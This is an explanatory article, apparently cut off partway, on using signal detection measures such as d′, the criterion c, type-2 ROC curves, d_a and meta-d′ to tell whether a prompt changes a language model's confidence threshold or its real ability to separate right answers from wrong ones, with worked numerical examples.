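# Separating criterion shifts from real discrimination in language model confidence reports

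## What is a confidence report, and what are the two ways it can change?

A confidence report is a language model's statement of how likely one of its own answers is to be right. It may be a number ("85%") or a phrase ("almost certain"). Developers like these reports because they arrive through the same text interface as the answer, even when the company that runs the model gives no access to its internals. Rewording the prompt can change the reports in two ways. The model may become more or less willing to report high confidence, whether its answers are right or wrong. Or its reports may become better or worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework that psychologists have used since the 1950s, separates these two changes.

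In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a neutral prompt to ask GPT-3.5 for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from seven benchmarks, including school arithmetic, object counting and law. In a "very cautious" version of the prompt, they also told the model that it was making important decisions, should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence, and should give low confidence on almost all answers. Average stated confidence fell on every benchmark, by about 15 points on sports questions and by 26 on arithmetic.

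What has anyone learned from this? So far, only that a model with an instruction to give low numbers gave lower numbers. The average would fall in the same way if the model had knocked 20 points off everything, or if it had marked down mainly the answers it had got wrong. Only the marking down of wrong answers would help a user decide what to check. (The model also answered afresh under each prompt, so the set of right answers may have changed as well.)

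### How researchers obtain a confidence report

Verbalized confidence is the certainty a model states in its output about an answer it has given. The simplest way to get it is to ask for the answer and the confidence in one reply. The prompt in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) does this by asking for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Other researchers ask after the model has answered. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model the question and its earlier answer, and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). A related method, P(True), asks for the probability that a finished answer is true.

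A model that reports its confidence does two tasks. Psychologists call answering the question the type-1 task and judging whether that answer is right the type-2 task. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), GPT-5 and two other models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative (type-1), then rated their confidence in that decision on a five-point scale (type-2). A model does the type-2 task well when it gives high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones, and it can be good at one task and poor at the other.

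A prompt can change a model's stated confidence while leaving its accuracy more or less the same. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models state higher confidence when playing an expert and lower confidence when playing a novice, with no notable change in how well they answer. Confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that models assign up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers supplied by a user.

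The main alternative is token-probability confidence, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to its answer instead of what it writes about itself. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Researchers average the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually with a geometric mean, so that a long answer does not get a low score just because it is long. The score is finely graded, but computing it requires these probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

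The token score and the verbalized number are both imperfect measurements of confidence, and a study has to make clear which one it is about. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two across 30 open models and eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across questions. That result doesn't support treating the verbalized number as a more or less faithful copy of the token score, and the paper doesn't call either one the truth. The token score also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang measured the probability of the same fixed answers after two different prompts, and the average was 0.149 after a bare question but 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

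### Calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, and it belongs to the type-1 task. Two further properties belong to the confidence reports. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers: of the answers given at 80%, about 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones, whatever the general level of the numbers. (Much of the literature calls it metacognitive sensitivity.)

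A common kind of finding concerns only calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated 88% confidence on average but got 79% of their answers right, which makes them overconfident by nine percentage points. These two averages don't show whether the models stated lower confidence on the answers they got wrong.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two hypothetical models to show the difference between calibration and discrimination. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for choosing which answers to check because they are all the same. Model B has an accuracy of 80%, and it reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88%, eight points above its accuracy, but a report of 60% always means that the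 answer is wrong.

Some real models resemble Model A but lack its good calibration. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether or not the answer is right.

Servajean and Servajean give an extreme example of the opposite case, in which someone reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect because the one-point difference separates right answers from wrong ones without error, but calibration is terrible because the answers given 99% are never right. A user who took the numbers at face value would trust every answer, while one who had checked them against a few known answers would read "99%" as "wrong" and know which answers to trust.

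The usual summary scores don't clearly separate these two changes. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

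Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Under a neutral prompt, it reports 90% confidence every time. A cautious prompt then lowers the numbers, and the table shows two ways it might do so. The last column gives the type-2 AUROC, which is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

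| Prompt | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% on all 100 answers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cautious, uniform cut | 70% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Cautious, selective cut | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

ECE falls from 0.20 to zero after either cut, but only the selective cut gives the user new information about which answers to doubt. It lowers confidence on 40 answers, which contain 24 of the 30 errors. ECE doesn't reflect this difference because it compares confidence with accuracy within each bin, without measuring how well the bins separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score does reflect that separation, but it also improves when only the overall confidence level improves, so a drop from 0.25 to 0.21 could by itself have come from either kind of change.

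Real data show the same disagreement between scores. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and recorded its confidence both with the answer and afterwards, as P(True). Confidence given with the answer had the better ECE (0.048 against 0.075), but P(True) had the better AUROC (0.959 against 0.937). For DeepSeek Flash, asking afterwards raised ECE from 0.029 to 0.133, largely because average confidence fell to 78% while accuracy was 91%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.956 to 0.920. I would not rely on the AUROC differences, since the models made only eight and nine errors respectively, and a changed rating on one error can move the figure noticeably. The drop in DeepSeek's average confidence is much harder to attribute to chance.

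### Evidence and a movable threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each answer comes with some amount of evidence that it is right. In a language model, this evidence can be any graded internal quantity and need not resemble a feeling of certainty. Right answers tend to come with more evidence than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap. For example, a popular misconception can have strong evidence behind it, and a lucky guess may have almost none.

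Now put a threshold somewhere along the scale of evidence. Answers above it get a report of high confidence and answers below it do not. The theory calls this threshold the criterion. If the criterion moves up, fewer answers clear it, and that goes for right and wrong answers alike: the model makes fewer confident mistakes and also withholds confidence from more answers that were fine. The overlap between the distributions is exactly what it was before. This is a criterion shift. If the distributions move apart, the same threshold catches more errors for the same loss of right answers, and that is a gain in discrimination. (A scale from 0 to 100 has many thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring values, and a general turn towards caution moves them up together.)

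The theory grew out of work on radar, and in 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets brought it into psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical stimuli. They faced much the same problem as the one here, since a listener who often reports hearing a faint tone may have good hearing or may just be quick to say yes.

Psychologists later applied the idea to people's confidence in their own judgments. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a subject who rates every trial as low confidence out of shyness or humility. This person may have a good sense of when they are wrong, but the ratings can't show it because every answer falls on the same side of the threshold. Small models that almost always report confidence near 100% pose the same problem at the other end of the scale. For these models, a score computed from token probabilities separates right answers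 from wrong ones much better than the stated numbers do, so the models have at least some information about which answers are right that their reports leave out.

A result from Zhou and colleagues complicates the opening case. On object counting, with a prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, they found that GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence to answers of which only about half were right. Under the very cautious prompt, answers at 100% were right about 90% of the time and answers at 10% about 10% of the time, and AUROC rose by 29%. On that benchmark, the cautious instruction seems to have done more than lower the numbers. It may have moved reports away from 100% so that they could reflect evidence the model already had. It may also have changed the answers themselves, and the comparison cannot rule that out.

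There is some direct evidence that prompts shift the criterion in language models, but it comes from type-1 judgments. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models classified texts under prompts designed to favour one response, for example by stating how common each kind of text was. In the 14 comparisons where the responses had room to move, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in only 3. These proportions may not hold for confidence reports, where the model judges its own answer.

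### Why the difference matters

When a different prompt changes a model's stated confidence, has the threshold moved, or have the reports become better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones?

Knowing which kind of change has occurred helps a developer decide what to repair. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) distinguishes models that need retraining from those that discriminate well but express their confidence badly, which need only recalibration. Recalibration means adjusting the stated numbers, for instance by reading every "95%" as 80% after a check against known answers. This takes little work, but as Kim and Kang point out, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling cannot improve it. If a cautious prompt merely lowers all the numbers, a developer could get the same benefit with arithmetic, without changing the prompt.

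People who run deployed systems have a more immediate worry, because these systems often act on a confidence cutoff. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8 because of the wording alone. If a system sends every answer below 0.8 to a human reviewer, the reviewer's workload changes with the phrasing, even if the reviewer doesn't see more of the errors.

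Sometimes a model's confidence does not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on attributing text to an author of a given age. For five of them, confidence on individual items was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. Sending those models' low-confidence answers to human review would have caught errors at a rate no better than chance, or worse. A prompt that made all six models sound more modest would not have helped.

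An evaluator comparing models or prompts faces the same ambiguity, since lower confidence can easily be mistaken for greater honesty. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical system that should admit it does not know, and refer the case to a clinician, when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing. A system that has only raised its threshold will refer more cases. These will include some it would have got right as well as some it would have got wrong, and the clinician has to work through them all.

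## How do d-prime, the criterion and the ROC curve tell the two changes apart?

Signal detection theory uses two numbers from each prompt. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers the model reports with high confidence. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it reports with high confidence. A more cautious prompt will usually lower both. Two short formulas show whether they fall by the amounts that a moved threshold would produce.

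### From two rates to d′ and c

Suppose that the two distributions of evidence, for right answers and for wrong ones, are bell-shaped (normal) curves of the same width. The hit rate then fixes where the threshold cuts the curve for right answers, and the false-alarm rate fixes where it cuts the curve for wrong ones. The function z turns each share into a position measured in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. (In Excel it is NORM.S.INV.) The formulas are

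d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

d′, or "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d′ is zero, the model is as likely to be confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold, and a positive value means the model is cautious. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in c, so it helps to check the sign convention before comparing two papers.

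Psychologists developed these formulas for type-1 tasks, such as reporting whether a tone was present. To apply them to confidence, researchers sort answers by whether they are right or wrong and whether confidence is high or low, then count a confident right answer as a hit. Fleming and Lau call the resulting measure type-2 d′.

### The same 1,000 answers under a neutral and a cautious prompt

A model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right and 400 wrong, and marks each answer as confident or not. Under a neutral prompt, it marks 540 of the right answers and 240 of the wrong ones as confident. The hit rate H is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.60, with z-values of 1.28 and 0.25. The difference between the z-values gives a d′ of 1.03. The criterion c is minus half their sum, or −0.77, which is lenient.

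Now the model gets a cautious prompt and marks the same answers again. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Prompt and outcome | Confident and right (of 600) | Confident and wrong (of 400) | d′ | c | Accuracy among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 540 | 240 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 69% |
| Cautious: pure shift | 360 | 88 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 80% |
| Cautious: real gain | 480 | 88 | 1.61 | −0.03 | 85% |
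| Cautious: loss | 360 | 160 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 69% |

In the pure shift, the model withdraws confidence from 180 right answers and 152 wrong ones, and d′ stays where it was. The real gain leaves the same 88 confident errors, but the price is only 60 right answers. (With this many answers, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.09, so the gap between 1.03 and 1.61 is well outside the noise.)

In the outcome where discrimination worsens, d′ halves. Confident errors fall by a third, from 240 to 160, but so do confident right answers, from 540 to 360. The model could have produced this outcome by downgrading a random third of its confident answers. Counting only confident errors would make this loss look like an improvement and would score the two outcomes as equal.

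Accuracy among the confident answers can also mislead as a measure of discrimination, even though it counts right answers too. It stays at 69% in the loss, although discrimination gets worse, and rises from 69% to 80% in the pure shift, although discrimination doesn't change. The rise is real, and a user who relies only on confident answers may well want it, but the model has not become better at recognizing its mistakes. Accuracy rises because wrong answers tend to sit lower on the scale of evidence, so raising the threshold removes a larger share of them (63% of the confident errors, against 33% of the confident right answers).

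Subtracting F from H doesn't help either, because the difference rises from 0.30 to 0.38 in the pure shift, which looks like an improvement. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) gives the example of two people who take a memory test on faces. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and so scores 84% correct. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, and scores 74%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, even though the second person's lower score suggests a worse memory. Wixted argues that using a plain percentage also means assuming something about how evidence turns into responses, only without stating it.

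The same confusion turns up in tests of language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked at a benchmark on which a model must decide whether to call a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. They separated the two kinds of example about equally well, so a developer would want to push them in opposite directions. (This is a type-1 decision about acting, and the paper's formulas for d′ and c are the ones above.)

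Jury instructions can have a similar effect to the cautious prompt. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished guilty defendants from innocent ones.

Both formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This will happen often with a model that gives high confidence to nearly everything. A common repair, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of right answers and to the number of wrong answers, before calculating the rates. *Represented but misread* uses it for c. The correction makes the results finite but can't add information that the reports lack. If the model in the example were confident in all 1,000 answers, its reports would not separate right answers from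 wrong ones, but the corrected d′ would still be 0.12, only because there are more right answers than wrong ones. Wixted advises treating a large number of extreme rates as a fault in the procedure and fixing that first.

### The ROC curve

A confident-or-not report has one threshold and gives one pair of rates, but a graded rating has several thresholds, so a single prompt can give several pairs. Suppose the neutral prompt had asked for a rating from 1 to 4, and the 540 and 240 answers above were those rated 2 or more.

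| Rating | Right answers | Wrong answers | H at this rating or higher | F at this rating or higher | d′ at this cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 180 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 180 | 152 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 60 | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |

To build the curve, we first count only the 4s as confident and calculate H and F. We then recalculate them counting the 3s and 4s as confident, and again counting everything from 2 up. Each pair of H and F values is a point on a graph with F along the bottom and H up the side, and the line through the points is the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A scale with four ratings gives three usable points, because H and F are always both 1 when every answer counts as confident.

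All three points have a d′ of 1.03, so they lie on the same ROC curve. The row for rating 3 has the same counts as the pure shift in the earlier table, with 360 right answers and 88 wrong ones. A developer with these ratings could have got the same effect as the cautious prompt by counting only 3s and 4s as confident.

When the threshold moves, the points slide along the ROC curve, down and to the left if the model becomes more cautious and up and to the right if it becomes more lenient. When discrimination improves, the whole curve bends further towards the top left corner, where every right answer is confident and no wrong one is. If discrimination disappears, the curve flattens into the diagonal, where the hit rate H equals the false alarm rate F.

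The area under the curve, AUROC, puts a single number on how far it bends. As the previous section explained, it is also the chance that a right answer drawn at random has higher confidence than a wrong one. With two normal curves of equal width, the formula follows directly. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer, and subtract the evidence for the wrong one from the evidence for the right one. The difference is d′ on average, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two draws add up. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

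AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ undoes z and turns a position back into a share. A d′ of 1.03 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.77, the real gain to 0.87 and the loss to 0.64.

The formula can also be inverted to give d′ = √2 · z(AUROC), and *Represented but misread* uses this version. The paper measures how strongly each model prefers one of two answers to the other, and calculates the AUROC from those graded preferences. A model that gives the same answer to nearly every text can then still get a meaningful d′, if its preference for that answer is a little stronger on the texts where that answer is right.

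With few rating levels, the area depends on how the curve is drawn. Joining the three points above and the two corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.746, while the smooth curve through the same points gives 0.766. Stanislaw and Todorov note that straight lines generally underestimate the area because the true curve bulges above them. The pairwise count, with half credit for ties, gives the same area as the straight lines. Most software computes AUROC by one of these last two methods, so a coarser scale tends to get a lower score.

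### Relabelling the reports

Kim and Kang noted that rescaling the reports cannot improve AUROC. The same is true of any strictly increasing function of the reports, which keeps higher numbers higher and equal numbers equal.

*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) states as a formal proposition that a strictly increasing relabelling of the confidence numbers leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC is an average over all pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, and the score of each pairing depends only on which number is higher or whether the two are tied. A strictly increasing relabelling preserves the order and any ties, so the average stays the same, but the Brier score can change.

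*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a drastic relabelling. A model trained by reinforcement learning was badly overconfident on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and reported confidences between 0.5 and 1.0. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method with one adjustable number, compressed these to between about 0.50 and 0.62. The order of the answers by confidence didn't change, and neither did the curve showing how many errors remain when the model answers only the share of questions it is most confident about.

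With a fixed cutoff of 0.8, some of this model's answers would count as confident before the squeeze and none would afterwards. H and F would both drop to zero, as if the model had become extremely cautious. A criterion shift in numerical reports amounts to this kind of change. We can describe the model as demanding more evidence before it writes "90", or as writing "70" where it used to write "90", but the reported numbers are the same. The shift changes H and F at a fixed cutoff but leaves AUROC the same.

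The relabelling has to be strict, though, meaning that different confidence values must stay different. If 85 and 90 both become 90, two answers that were ranked differently are now tied, and AUROC can change, as discussed below.

### When the two curves differ in width

So far we have assumed that the two distributions of evidence have the same width. If their widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold, and a model that has only adopted a stricter threshold can appear to discriminate better.

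Confidence reports give a particular reason to worry about this. In a task with two possible answers, confidence ought to depend on how far the evidence lies from the boundary between them. Wrong answers tend to bunch just past the boundary, on the wrong side, while right answers stretch out a long way from it. Fleming and Lau cite a mathematical result that, when the type-1 distributions are normal and equally wide, the type-2 distributions are of unequal width and far from normal. They also cite simulations in which a change of bias alone altered type-2 d′. (This is one reason why psychologists turned to meta-d′, which starts from the type-1 distributions instead.)

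To check for unequal widths, plot z(H) against z(F) instead of H against F. If both distributions are normal, the curve becomes a straight line, the z-ROC:

z(H) = a + s · z(F)

The slope s is the standard deviation of the evidence for wrong answers divided by that for right answers. A slope below 1 means that the evidence for right answers is more spread out. The intercept a is the height of the line where z(F) is zero, which is the point at which half of the wrong answers are confident. Putting the line into the formula for d′ gives

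d′ = a + (s − 1) · z(F)

If the slope s is 1, the last term disappears and d′ is the same at every threshold. Otherwise, d′ changes as the threshold moves.

Suppose a = 1.1 and s = 0.7, and a cautious prompt moves only the threshold, so that z(F) falls from 0.25 to −0.77. The false-alarm rate falls from 0.60 to 0.22, as in the 1,000-question example, and the hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0.71. d′ rises from 1.025 to 1.331, even though both points lie on the same line. An evaluator with only those four rates would wrongly conclude that the prompt had improved discrimination by 30%.

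The remedy is an index that uses the whole line:

d_a = a · √(2/(1 + s²))

d_a is the distance between the two peaks divided by an average of the two widths (their root mean square). In the example, it is 1.27 both before and after the shift. The area under the smooth curve, Φ(d_a/√2), also stays the same, at 0.82. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. Since a equals z(H) − s · z(F), one can calculate d_a from a single pair of rates once s is known. (*LLMs as Signal Detectors* prints this version with s multiplying z(H) instead, which would give a value that changes along the line.) *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* uses a matching criterion, c_a, which also allows for the slope. In the example, c_a rises from −0.73 to 0.10, so it still shows the shift towards caution.

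Estimating s requires at least two points on the line. A confident-or-not report under one prompt gives only one point, which is not enough to tell whether the two curves have equal widths.

In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) reanalysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a faint pattern or letter was present. Average d′ was 1.85, while average d_a, with the slope taken from confidence ratings, was 1.43. d′ was inflated more for people with stricter criteria, reliably so in 10 of the 11 datasets. The paper also describes a theoretical observer with a true d_a of 1.18, whose ordinary d′ ranges from 0.67 to 1.33 depending on the threshold. A weaker observer, with a d_a of 0.39, has a d′ of exactly zero at a lenient threshold. A finding of "no discrimination" can therefore also be false, and a model that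 readily reports high confidence is the sort of observer that would produce this error.

Those are type-1 judgments by humans. The nearest evidence for language models comes from Cacioli, who built type-2 curves from the token-probability confidence of four small open models on trivia questions. The z-ROC slopes were 0.78 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.91 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.01 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and 1.18 for Llama-3-8B-Base. By the formula above, the threshold move in the example would raise Mistral's d′ by about 0.23 and lower Llama-3-8B-Base's by about 0.19, even though discrimination would be unchanged in both.

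The points in Cacioli's data lay close to straight lines, which is some support for the theory. Applied to the four published values of d_a, the area formula gives areas of 0.786, 0.831, 0.759 and 0.851 (in the order above), close to the measured AUROCs of 0.792, 0.833, 0.760 and 0.847. These results are for token probabilities, however. Verbalized reports take far fewer values, and there is less reason to expect their curves to fit the theory this well.

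The slope is also harder to estimate than the area. For Llama-3-8B-Base on the trivia questions, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* gives a slope of 0.78 from a line through the points, and an s of 1.17 from fitting the two distributions directly. These estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, so they imply opposite directions for the false change in d′. All of these measures also depend on how the answers are marked. Cacioli later found that the automatic scorer had missed many right answers inside longer sentences. Correcting this lowered Mistral's d_a from 1.475 to 1.123, which moved it from above Llama-3-8B-Instruct to below it. With graded reports, AUROC seems the safer main measure, with d_a and the slope alongside to show the curve's shape.

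### How many levels the reports keep apart

AUROC has its own weakness, which comes from ties. A model's evidence may be finely graded while its reports take only a few values, and models do cluster on a handful of round numbers. The resolution of the reports is the number of levels of evidence they distinguish, and a prompt can change it without changing the evidence.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let the evidence for each answer be low, middle or high.

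| Evidence | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the model reports all three levels faithfully, a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one in 60% of pairings (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4). Another 28% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.60 + 0.14 = 0.74.

Now suppose that the evidence stays the same, but the model writes "95%" for both high and middle evidence and "60%" for low. It then writes "95%" for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and AUROC falls to 0.65. If it instead merges the bottom two levels and writes "95%" only for high evidence, those shares are 60% and 20%, and AUROC is 0.70.

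A prompt that gets the model to use three confidence values instead of two might raise AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74. This is an improvement for a user who sees only the reports, because they now separate more of the errors from the correct answers. But it doesn't show that the model has better evidence about which of its answers are right. The object-counting result from Zhou and colleagues may be an example of such a gain.

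The rise in AUROC from 0.65 to 0.70 also comes from a criterion shift, not better discrimination. Both versions use two values, and they differ only in that the line between "60%" and "95%" has moved up. The same thing happens in the 1,000-question example. With only confident-or-not reports, the straight-line AUROC is (1 + H − F)/2, which rises from 0.65 under the neutral prompt to 0.69 after the pure criterion shift. For two-value reports, d′ changes less. It is 1.03 and 1.09 in the three-level example, and 1.03 both times in the larger one. So the usual claim that AUROC is free of bias holds only for reports with enough levels, and models often give coarser ones.

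Counting the distinct confidence values in use is therefore sensible whenever AUROC changes. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports this count as a separate result. GPT-5-nano gave near-constant confidence, and the paper keeps such models in the comparison as single-level cases. Constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, however good the evidence behind it. More levels don't guarantee better ranking, however. On a language inference task with GPT-4o-mini, a score built from answers to sub-tasks had 228 levels, but its ranking quality was comparable to that of a score with fewer levels.

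One can test whether a model's confidence report leaves out evidence the model has by measuring its confidence in another way. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) did this with four activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about the internal activity of another model. When an oracle wrote its confidence as a number, the number poorly predicted which answers were right. When the researchers asked the same question with five verbal labels and measured the probability the oracle assigned to each label, AUROC was higher for all four oracles. Part of that gap could come from the switch to labels, but it fits the idea that the model still had information that was missing from the written number.

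### What a moved criterion leaves open

A pure shift in c can come from a change in the threshold or a change in the evidence. Since c is the distance between the threshold and the midpoint of the two curves, it rises by the same amount whether the threshold moves up or both curves move down by that distance. A cautious prompt might make the model require more evidence before it claims confidence, or it might lower the evidence for every answer equally and leave the threshold where it was. The data can't distinguish these two cases, so a shift in c doesn't establish that the model has adopted a stricter policy about when to claim confidence, though it is often taken to mean that.

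In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated observers who judged lines as long or short under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow tails make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The illusion changed the length that each observer perceived but not the threshold for calling a line long. Because this changed c but not d′, a researcher who saw only the responses could easily have concluded that the tails had changed the observers' willingness to say "long".

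A preference for one word can also affect the criterion. Dong and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about whether using a tool was wise, then reversed some questions so that "no" meant going ahead. This let them separate reluctance to act from a preference for the word "no". For four of the 16 models tested, most of the apparent reluctance was a preference for the word, while the other 12 stayed conservative after the correction. A model that answers "no" to "Are you confident?" could likewise be reluctant to claim confidence or could prefer the word "no".

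These distinctions matter to anyone who wants to explain the shift, but they make no practical difference to a user who only reads the reports, because the same answers get the same marks. The table below shows the main patterns, assuming the answers are the same under both prompts.

| Pattern between two prompts | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| H and F both fall; d′ or graded AUROC holds steady | A criterion shift, or an equal drop in the evidence for every answer |
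| The whole ROC curve moves towards the top left, with the same number of report levels | A real gain in discrimination |
| Confident errors fall, but d′ and AUROC fall too | A loss of discrimination behind a more cautious tone |
| d′ changes; d_a and the area under the smooth curve hold steady | A criterion shift with unequal widths |
| Average confidence changes; the order of the answers and all ties stay the same | A relabelling, which recalibration can undo |
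| AUROC changes along with the number of values in use | A change in report resolution, possibly with the same evidence |
| AUROC changes, but the reports have only two values | Ambiguous: a moved threshold can do this, so compare d′ as well |

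## Which measure suits which task, and when does meta-d′ mislead?

The comparisons so far kept the answers fixed and changed only the confidence reports. Often the answers change too, because an evaluator compares two models or two sets of questions, or because a new prompt also affects the answers. Type-2 AUROC and type-2 d′ are then hard to interpret because both depend on how well the model does the type-1 task. Psychologists usually correct for this with meta-d′, which works for questions with two possible answers but not for open questions such as trivia.

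### Why confidence reports look better on easy tasks

Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The evidence tends to be higher for positive sentences, and the model answers "positive" when it exceeds a type-1 threshold. The type-1 d′ is the distance between the evidence for positive sentences and the evidence for negative ones. Let the model be confident whenever the evidence lies more than one standard deviation from the threshold, in either direction. The table applies this rule to three cases, with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. (The AUROC column treats the distance from the threshold as a finely graded rating.)

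| Case | Type-1 d′ | Type-1 c | Accuracy | Type-2 H | Type-2 F | Type-2 d′ | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sentences | 1 | 0 | 69% | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Easy sentences | 2 | 0 | 84% | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Easy sentences, with a lean towards "negative" | 2 | 1 | 74% | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The model judges its own answers the same way in all three cases. Type-2 d′ doubles on the easy sentences only because the type-1 evidence is better, so more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones fall far from the threshold.

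When the model leans towards "negative", by contrast, it makes nearly all its errors on positive sentences. Many of these errors lie well below the raised threshold, so the model is confident in more of its errors than before. Both type-2 measures fall, although the model can still tell positive sentences from negative ones equally well.

Galvin, Podd and colleagues (2003) derived this dependence for two-way tasks in *Type 2 tasks in the theory of signal detectability*. In these tasks, the type-1 d′ and c largely determine the two type-2 distributions, which are not normal.

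The confidence thresholds for the two answers matter too. In *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, Maniscalco and Lau (2014) take the case in the second row of the table and make the observer stricter about one answer than the other. They move the threshold for a confident "negative" out to 1.5 standard deviations and the threshold for a confident "positive" in to 0.76. F stays at 0.14, but H drops from 0.59 to 0.54. A prompt that made a model more cautious about only one of its two answers could therefore appear to reduce its discrimination.

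### How meta-d′ works

Maniscalco and Lau's meta-d′ measures the quality of confidence ratings in the same units as type-1 d′, so it can be divided by d′.

1. Calculate the type-1 d′ and c from the answers alone. In the sentiment example, a hit is now the answer "positive" to a positive sentence, and a false alarm is the answer "positive" to a negative one.
2. Work out the ratings of an ideal observer, who bases confidence on the distance between the evidence and the type-1 threshold, with no loss of information along the way. If c₂ is the threshold for a confident "positive", the share of right "positive" answers that get high confidence is H₂ = [1 − Φ(c₂ − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]. For wrong "positive" answers, the formula has + d′/2 in both places. The formulas for "negative" answers are mirror images.
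3. Search for the value of d′ that makes the observed ratings most likely under these formulas. The confidence thresholds may move freely during the search, but c/d′ stays at its type-1 value. The result is meta-d′.
4. Divide meta-d′ by the actual d′. This is the M-ratio.

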